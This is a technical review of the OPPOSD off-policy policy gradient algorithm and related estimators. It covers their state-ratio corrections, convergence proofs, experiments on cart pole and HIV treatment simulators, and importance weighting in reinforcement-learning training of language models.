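In the two-state example, the state ratio has a mean square of $(1.72^2+0.28^2)/2\approx1.52$. A single action ratio has a mean square of $(1.8^2+0.2^2)/2=1.64$, so a product of $t$ action ratios has a mean square of $1.64^t$, or about 141 at $t=10$. OPPOSD's full weight, $w\rho$, has a mean square of about 2.5 at any horizon.

The saving comes from averaging over paths. There are 512 sequences of ten actions that end in B, and their trajectory weights range from less than one millionth to 357. What happens after B doesn't depend on which sequence led there, so one can replace all these weights with their average, 1.8. At the starting step the average is 1. Discounting gives the starting step 10% of the total and later steps 90%, which again gives $0.1\cdot1+0.9\cdot1.8=1.72$.

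Qiang Liu and colleagues tested the estimator on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic simulator. On the taxi problem it was almost as accurate as averaging rewards collected with the target policy. Longer trajectories made it more accurate, while the methods that use trajectory weights got worse. The target policy was fixed in all these tests, but in OPPOSD it changes with every update, so the estimate of $w$ has to be updated too.

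### Padding the data

The theorem requires the behavior policy to visit every state, but in the augmented MDP it never enters the zero-reward state $s_{abs}$. Yao Liu and colleagues simulate the missing steps, which they can do because they defined $s_{abs}$ themselves and know exactly what leads there.

They choose a small probability $\epsilon$ and go through the recorded steps. If the behavior policy never takes some of the actions available in a state, they keep the record with probability $1-\epsilon$. With probability $\epsilon$, they replace the recorded action with a random unused one, change the next state to $s_{abs}$, and replace the rest of the trajectory with steps that stay there. The result is a valid sample from a slightly different behavior policy, $\tilde\mu$, which the algorithm uses in place of $\mu$ in both ratios.

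Suppose doctors prescribe drugs A and B equally often and never C. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the padded policy prescribes them with probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. A target policy that prescribes C 20% of the time has an action ratio of 20 on the simulated steps. These steps add nothing directly to the gradient because their value is zero, but they make the estimate of $w$ noisier. A larger $\epsilon$ would lower the ratio but discard more real data. Even at 0.01, if every state has an unused action, only about 13% of 200-step trajectories are kept in full. The paper's experiments don't show how well padding works, since their behavior policies gave every action some probability and so needed none.

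### What the estimator needs to know

Later in 2019, Islam, Teru and colleagues objected in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* that OPPOSD needs explicit knowledge of the model dynamics and is therefore hard to scale up. The claim about dynamics is wrong, because $L(w,f)$ is an average over recorded transitions and starting states, and computing it doesn't require knowing $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The OPPOSD paper does mention known dynamics, but only those of the artificial state $s_{abs}$.

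Islam and colleagues were right that OPPOSD had only been tested on simple problems. Their own method penalizes the target policy for visiting different states from the behavior policy, using neural networks to estimate the two state distributions. It improved three standard algorithms on most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. But it needs recent data from a policy close to the target to estimate the target policy's state distribution. OPPOSD doesn't need such data, which a fixed dataset may not contain.

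OPPOSD does need the probability with which the behavior policy chose each action. A website that randomizes its recommendations can record these probabilities, but a hospital would have to estimate them, and any error would enter both the state ratio and the gradient. Mousavi, Li and Liu, two of whom had worked on the 2018 estimator, described the need for these probabilities as a practical limitation in *Black-box Off-policy Estimation For Infinite-horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), along with the requirement that the data come from the behavior policy's stationary distribution. They proposed a method that needs neither. DualDICE, another estimator from 2019, also works without behavior probabilities.

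### Accuracy and tuning of newer estimators

*AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) returned to averaging over trajectories. For each state, its estimator averages the discounted trajectory weights of all recorded visits and rescales the result. When there are too many states to average each one separately, a neural network learns the average by ordinary regression, which is simpler than searching for a worst test function. However, this method brings trajectory weights back into the calculation. Discounting shrinks them, but in the two-state example their mean square would still grow by about 33% per step.

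Che and colleagues compared several estimators on classic control problems and simulated robots, with a discount factor of 0.95. Most of the older ratio estimators were less accurate than off-policy temporal-difference learning, which estimates values step by step and doesn't correct the state distribution. AVG-DICE had the lowest error on most tasks, but they had tuned it for this setup and used published settings for the other methods, which they acknowledged gave it a small advantage. On a simulated walking robot, AVG-DICE was less accurate than temporal-difference learning when they changed the discount factor without retuning. The comparison did not include the 2018 estimator that OPPOSD uses.

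All these methods are hard to tune. In ordinary regression, one can choose the settings that best predict held-out data. Nobody observes the true state ratio, so estimates of it can't be checked this way. A low loss may only mean that the test functions were too limited to reveal the error.

van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a correction that works on the output of any ratio estimator. It assumes that the estimated ratios may be wrong in size but roughly right in order. The method looks for an increasing function of the estimates that satisfies the balance condition for every test function that depends only on the corrected ratio. If an estimator gave 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, this would recover 0.28 and 1.72. If it gave 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, no increasing function could repair it.

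They tried the correction on four estimators. On a standard set of simulated robot data, the average error in the policy's value fell from 2.99 to 0.71, and on a version of the cart-and-pole task it fell from 0.176 to 0.110. But the average error rose for one of the four estimators, neural FORE, from 0.465 to 1.03. It also rose by 17% when the effective sample size was low because a few records carried most of the weight. So the correction is least reliable when the target policy is far from the data, which is also when the state ratio matters most.

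Both papers tested how accurately the ratios estimate a policy's return, but not whether they improve a policy gradient. OPPOSD still needs the ratio to compute its gradient, even though temporal-difference learning did well in the first comparison.

### Language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the better responses more likely. Because long responses take time to generate, an older copy of the model (the behavior policy) often writes them in large batches while the current model (the target policy) continues to learn. GRPO, a widely used method, weights each token by its own probability ratio, within limits, but like Off-PAC it has no state ratio.

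Here the state is the question plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, showed that the state ratio is therefore

$$\frac{d_t^\pi(s_t)}{d_t^\mu(s_t)}=\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}\frac{\pi(o_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(o_i\mid s_i)},$$

where $o_i$ is the $i$-th token. Multiplying by the current token's ratio gives the full trajectory weight. In the two-state example, 512 paths shared one average weight. Here each state has a single path, so there is nothing to average and the variance saving disappears. Unlike in a hospital, the ratio is known exactly, but it varies too much to use.

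Cai and colleagues calculated the variance assuming that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. The product of $t$ ratios then has variance $e^{t\sigma^2}-1$. If a typical token ratio is within about 5% of 1, the variance after 10,000 tokens is about 70 billion.

Two methods from 2026 replace the product of ratios with a more stable quantity, at the expense of some bias. In January, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) introduced MinPRO, which multiplies the current token's ratio by the smallest earlier ratio in the response. The idea is that one very low ratio is enough to show that the current model would be unlikely to write this text. In October, Cai and colleagues presented TAPO, which takes the geometric mean of all ratios up to the current token.

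Suppose three earlier tokens have ratios of 1.2, 0.5 and 1.5, and the current one has 1.1. The exact weight is 0.99. GRPO would use 1.1, MinPRO 0.55 and TAPO about 0.998. MinPRO's minimum can never rise, so later tokens tend to count for less. In one of the researchers' training runs, the average weight was 0.25 in the first tenth of a response and 0.20 in the last.

TAPO's geometric mean discards most of the correction's size. After 10,000 tokens, a mean of 0.999 corresponds to an exact weight of about 0.00005, and a mean of 1.001 to one of about 22,000. TAPO partly compensates by narrowing the range of weights it accepts in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ as the text gets longer.

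Lei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 17,000 mathematics questions, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. To create a mismatch, they stored each batch of responses for a set number of training steps before using it. Each step contained 16 updates, so a two-step delay meant the responses came from a model 32 to 47 updates old. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy (%) on seven mathematics benchmarks. GSPO uses one weight for the whole response, CISPO caps extreme token ratios without discarding the tokens, and M2PO filters out tokens to limit the mismatch.

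| Method | No delay | Delay of 2 steps | Delay of 4 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

MinPRO's lead over M2PO is small, and the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on these same benchmarks. MinPRO did hold up well with older data, scoring 57.2 after a delay of 16 steps. The tests that replaced the minimum with other summaries, at a delay of four steps, are more informative. The full product scored 52.7, below the 56.6 that CISPO reached with no correction for earlier tokens. The geometric mean scored 57.3, but without TAPO's narrowing limits, so this did not test TAPO itself.

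Cai and colleagues reported that TAPO improved on GRPO by an average of up to 48% on mathematics problems and 12% on programming problems. They also found that GRPO and GSPO eventually collapsed as responses grew longer, while TAPO kept improving. However, GRPO is a weak baseline. It averaged 27.7 on four mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO, a variant that also uses only single-token ratios, reached 34.6.

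TAPO's gradient formula has the same form as equation (2), a state ratio multiplied by an action ratio. Both formulas follow from the policy gradient theorem, so their similarity is not evidence of influence. Lei and colleagues start from that theorem and cite neither the OPPOSD paper nor the 2018 estimator.

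## The algorithm, its convergence guarantee and its experiments

OPPOSD trains separate neural networks for the policy, the critic and the state ratio. It updates the critic and the state ratio before each policy step along the corrected gradient.

### The procedure

Training starts from an imitation of the behavior policy. Yao Liu and colleagues adjust the policy network for 2,000 iterations to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, then fit the critic and the state ratio to this copy. With a perfect copy the ratio would be 1 in every state, but they estimate it anyway to allow for errors in the imitation. If the data have gaps in coverage, they also pad them with simulated steps to the zero-reward state. In their experiments, each policy step then went as follows:

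1. Update the state ratio 50 times with the kernel loss, using batches of 200 transitions.
2. Update the critic 10 times, using batches of 5,000.
3. Draw another batch $B$ of 5,000 records and divide each estimated ratio $\hat w(s)$ by the batch average $\bar w$.
4. Move the policy's parameters along the estimated gradient:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{(s,a)\in B}\frac{\hat w(s)}{\bar w}\,\rho(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a).$$

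Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The printed algorithm has a minus sign in place of the plus, which would lower the return. This is a misprint, since the appendix describes the method as gradient ascent.

The value $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the recorded reward plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. The algorithm can also use recorded rewards from several steps, controlled by a parameter $\lambda$, but that would again mean multiplying action ratios across steps. The experiments set $\lambda=0$, which avoids this.

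Dividing by $\bar w$ works because the true state ratio averages 1 over the data. If every network output is twice its correct value, the division removes the error. The division is essential at $\gamma=1$, because the balance condition then determines the ratio only up to a constant factor. It also limits each normalized ratio to at most the batch size, 5,000.

The algorithm makes many inner updates because off-policy critic estimates are noisy and because the usual theory of actor-critic methods requires the critic to converge faster than the policy. It does not reinitialize either network after a policy step.

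For the ratio and policy updates, the algorithm draws later steps less often to match the discounted state distribution. At $\gamma=0.98$, it draws the last of 200 steps about 2% as often as the first. Liu and colleagues also tried two versions without this resampling, one of which also dropped the discounting from the ratio. The results did not differ significantly on their HIV simulator.

### The convergence guarantee

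Theorem 3 of the paper limits the size of the true gradient, averaged over the first $K$ policies $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla_\theta R^{\theta_k}\big\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2V_{\max}}{K}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}O\!\left(\frac{G_{\max}^2}{\nu_{\min}^2}\big(\varepsilon_{w,k}^2V_{\max}^2+\varepsilon_{Q,k}^2w_{\max}^2\big)\right).$$

The terms $\varepsilon_{w,k}^2$ and $\varepsilon_{Q,k}^2$ are the mean squared errors of the ratio and the critic at step $k$. The first part of the bound shrinks as training continues. The second part shrinks only if the two estimates improve. The theorem assumes that

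- the derivatives of the action probabilities are at most $G_{\max}$ in size;
- no action has a value above $V_{\max}$;
- the policy that collected the data takes every action with probability at least $\nu_{\min}$;
- the true and estimated state ratios never exceed $w_{\max}$;
- the return changes smoothly with the parameters, so that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved.

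The first, second and last are standard for policy gradients. The other two depend on the data. Liu and colleagues write that padding guarantees a minimum action probability, but it adds probability only to actions the behavior policy never takes, so very rare actions keep their tiny probabilities. For the state ratio, they suggest treating states visited less often than $1/w_{\max}$ as uncovered, much like the threshold in their 2020 paper.

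The core of the proof is short. Let $\delta_k$ be the error in the estimated gradient at step $k$. With a step size of $1/L$, smoothness gives

$$R^{\theta_{k+1}}\ \ge\ R^{\theta_k}+\frac{1}{2L}\Big(\big\|\nabla_\theta R^{\theta_k}\big\|^2-\|\delta_k\|^2\Big).$$

The return rises whenever the true gradient is larger than the error. Since the return has a maximum, the gradient can't stay much larger than the error for long. Adding up the steps gives a first term of $2LV_{\max}/K$. The paper's version lacks the factor $L$, which is dropped in the last line of the appendix's algebra.

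The theorem guarantees convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point could be the best policy, but also a local optimum or a flat region. The bound also applies to the average over all the policies produced during training, so the last policy may be worse than an earlier one.

### The missing sampling noise

The appendix has a more serious problem in how it bounds $\delta_k$. Its variance calculation compares a record's estimated contribution, $\hat w\rho\,\nabla\log\pi\,\hat Q$, with the same record's correct contribution, $w\rho\,\nabla\log\pi\,Q$. The difference is zero if the ratio and the critic are perfect, but even then a single record's contribution can be far from the true gradient, which is the average of the correct contributions over all possible records.

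The example in which Off-PAC's gradient is zero shows the size of this effect. With the exact ratio and exact values, a record of going left in $s_1$ contributes 4, a record of going right in $s_1$ contributes $-2$, and records from $s_2$ contribute 0. The first two kinds each make up a quarter of the second-step records, so the average contribution is 1/2, which is the true gradient. The variance is 4.75, whereas the appendix's bound would put it at zero.

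Averaging over 5,000 independent records reduces the variance to about 0.001, so the omission may do little harm in practice. But it undermines the paper's conclusion that the average squared gradient tends to zero whenever the errors in the ratio and critic do. With a fixed step size, convergence to zero also requires exact averages or ever larger batches. Logged data can provide neither, because even the average over the entire dataset differs from the true gradient. The errors in the ratio and critic eventually stop shrinking for the same reason. With a fixed dataset, one can at most expect to reach policies whose true gradient is small, and how small depends on the amount of data.

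The theorem also doesn't exactly apply to the program Liu and colleagues ran, because they used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step, and added a bonus for keeping the policy random.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, still counted OPPOSD as one of only two off-policy actor-critic methods with a convergence proof that avoided strong assumptions about the quality of the estimates. Their main criticism was that errors in the ratio and critic may leave a large bias. They also thought the inner loop wasted samples, although with a fixed dataset the extra updates take more computing time but require no new data.

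### Cart pole and HIV treatment

Liu and colleagues tested OPPOSD on two simulated problems. In cart pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The data were 500 trajectories from a policy that pushed at random and scored 22 on average, against 200 for the best possible policy. When the pole fell early, they repeated the last state for the remaining steps, so nearly nine-tenths of the 100,000 recorded steps were repeats. They used $\gamma=1$ for this problem.

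The second problem was a simulator of HIV treatment. Every five days for 1,000 days, the policy decides whether to give each of two types of drug, so it has four possible actions. Six numbers describe the patient's cells and virus. The reward rises with the immune cells that target HIV and falls slightly with each drug given, so a good policy has to interrupt treatment at the right times. A random policy almost never reaches a rewarding state. The researchers therefore partly trained a policy by letting it interact with the simulator, then collected 1,000 trajectories from a mixture that followed this policy 70% of the time and acted at random 30%. The mixture had a return of $1.5\times10^7$.

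The researchers mainly compared their algorithm with Off-PAC, which used the same kind of networks, the same imitation-based initialization and the same repeated critic updates, so the state ratio was the only intended difference. They ran each method ten times with different datasets and random seeds, and in each run both methods learned from the same data. After every 100 policy updates, they evaluated the current policy by running it for 20 trajectories.

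On both problems, OPPOSD improved a lot on the behavior policy and eventually outperformed Off-PAC. The two performed similarly early in training, especially on cart pole. This is what one would expect if the state ratio explains the later gap, because a policy that has just imitated the behavior policy still visits much the same states. On the HIV simulator, Off-PAC barely improved on the behavior policy.

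Liu and colleagues also ran SAC and ACER on fixed data, after re-deriving SAC's updates for discrete actions. According to the abstract of *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with Stationary Distribution Correction*, OPPOSD significantly improved on "several strong baselines". But SAC and ACER were designed to keep collecting data as they learn, so a fixed dataset puts them at a disadvantage. A better test would have included algorithms designed for fixed data, such as fitted Q iteration, which learns values by repeated regression. The researchers left a detailed comparison with value-based methods to future work. Their experiments are good evidence that the state correction helps a policy gradient, but they don't show that a policy gradient is the best way to use logged data.

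The experiments also provide little evidence about the augmented MDP, since both behavior policies gave every action a probability of at least 7.5%. The HIV problem was difficult because good states were rare in the data, which the augmented MDP does not address.

### Choosing among saved policies

On the HIV simulator, OPPOSD's final policy was very good in some runs and noticeably worse in others. A hospital can't try every policy on patients and keep the best, as a researcher can in a simulator, so Liu and colleagues tested whether off-policy evaluation could pick the best one.

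They ran OPPOSD five times on one HIV dataset and saved the policy every 1,000 updates. They then collected a second dataset with the same behavior policy and used it to estimate each saved policy's return, with the method Qiang Liu and colleagues published in 2018. The second dataset matters because part of a policy's apparent success may come from chance patterns in its training data, which are unlikely to recur in new data.

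The researchers ran the whole procedure twice. The correlations between estimated and true returns were 0.80 and 0.71, so the estimates explained about 64% and 50% of the variation in true returns. The estimates were accurate enough to be useful for choosing a policy, as the one with the highest estimate had a much higher true return than both the behavior policy and the best result from Off-PAC.

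The same check could help choose training settings such as the policy's learning rate, which was 200 times smaller on the HIV simulator than on cart pole. However, the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, so judging how well the chosen policy will perform would require a third dataset. New data from the same behavior policy are also likely to lack the same rare states, so a policy that depends on those states could pass the check when it shouldn't.

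### The smallest possible error

Theorem 3 takes the errors in the ratio and critic as given. The following year, Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients*, asked how accurately *any* method could estimate a policy gradient from $n$ logged trajectories. They studied problems with a fixed number of steps, $H+1$, and derived a lower limit on the mean squared error for large $n$. It applies to all "regular" estimators, meaning roughly those that tiny changes in the environment do not upset. The limit itself is at most

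$$\frac{C\,R_{\max}^2\,G\,(H+1)^2(H+2)^2}{4n},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $G$ limits the size of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$, and $C$ limits the full weight $w\rho$. If $C$ doesn't grow with the horizon, doubling a long horizon multiplies this expression by about 16. In the two-state example from the previous section, going from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the mean square of the trajectory weights by 141.

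The slower growth depends on the Markov assumption. Kallus and Uehara concluded that exponential growth is generally unavoidable without it, but their printed theorem doesn't quite show this. The theorem assumes that every action ratio is at least some constant, and its bound contains that constant to the power $2H$. Since action ratios average 1, the constant can't be above 1, so the bound doesn't grow with $H$. The conclusion follows if the mean *square* of each ratio stays above 1 by a fixed margin, as in the two-state example, where it is 1.64.

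Their own estimator, EOPPG (Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradient), reaches the limit. Write $m_t$ for the full weight $w\rho$ at step $t$, $q_t$ for the value of an action and $v_t$ for the value of a state. The starting point is a doubly robust formula for the return:

$$v_0(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{H}m_t\big(r_t+v_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-q_t(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

It takes the predicted return from the starting state and adds a weighted correction for every prediction error along the trajectory. Differentiating it with respect to the policy's parameters gives the gradient estimate:

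$$\nabla v_0+\sum_{t=0}^{H}\Big[\nabla m_t\,(r_t+v_{t+1}-q_t)+m_t\,(\nabla v_{t+1}-\nabla q_t)\Big].$$

This requires estimates of four functions: the weight, the action value and the derivative of each. EOPPG learns them on one part of the data and averages the formula over the rest, then swaps the parts. As the data grow, the result approaches the true gradient if any one of three pairs is correct:

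- the action values and their derivatives, since both brackets then average zero and $\nabla v_0$ alone is the gradient;
- the weights and their derivatives, since errors in the values then cancel between one step and the next;
- the weights and the action values.

OPPOSD's gradient corresponds to the last pair. Setting both estimated derivatives to zero reduces EOPPG's formula to one with the same expected value as equation (2) when the weights and values are exact. Equation (2) does not correct for errors in either. If the ratio and the critic are both 10% too high everywhere, OPPOSD's gradient before normalization is 21% too high. In EOPPG the bias depends on products of errors, such as the error in the weights times the error in the derivative of the values. The estimates of the four functions can therefore converge fairly slowly. With 10,000 trajectories, errors that shrink as $n^{-1/4}$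 are around 10%, and their products are around 1%, which is also the scale of ordinary sampling error.

Kallus and Uehara criticized OPPOSD for not reaching the lower limit and for assuming that a stationary distribution exists. The second objection applies only when $\gamma=1$, because the discounted state distribution always exists. Their convergence theorem resembles Theorem 3 but keeps the whole gradient error, including sampling noise. They show that this error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ across all policies in the class. Their theory therefore relates the final accuracy to the size of the dataset, which OPPOSD's proof doesn't do.

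Their experiments did not include OPPOSD. On an artificial problem with 50 steps and a single policy parameter, EOPPG estimated the gradient more accurately than two methods that use trajectory weights, and it led to better policies. EOPPG also kept converging when they added noise to two of the four functions.

### Later gradient estimators

EOPPG covers fixed-horizon problems and, in outline, average-reward problems. Xu and colleagues found that it doesn't extend easily to discounted returns, which depend on the starting states. They derived a discounted version, DR-Off-PAC, that has the same three-way protection and doesn't need the behavior policy's probabilities. It updates the policy and all the estimates together, without an inner loop. They proved that, with linear models of the four functions, the method approaches an optimal policy, up to an error that depends on how well those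 models fit.

Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Estimation of Off-Policy Policy Gradient via Double Fitted Iteration*, objected to estimating the ratio at all. The ratio is a function over every state and may be very complicated, while the gradient is one number per policy parameter, so learning the ratio to get the gradient may mean solving a harder problem than necessary. This objection applies to OPPOSD as much as to EOPPG.

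Their method, FPG, works backward from the last step, using regression to estimate the action values and their derivatives. It is equivalent to EOPPG with the weights and their derivatives set to zero, so it relies entirely on the first of the three pairs. It doesn't require behavior probabilities, and its error depends on an average measure of mismatch between the policies, the chi-square divergence, instead of the largest ratio. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart, the largest ratio is infinite, but the chi-square divergence is only about 1.7.

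For FPG, Ni and colleagues have to assume that the chosen class of functions can represent the exact result of every regression step. When the functions are linear and meet this condition, no estimator has a lower error than FPG on large datasets. If the condition fails, FPG has no weights to correct the mistakes in its value estimates.
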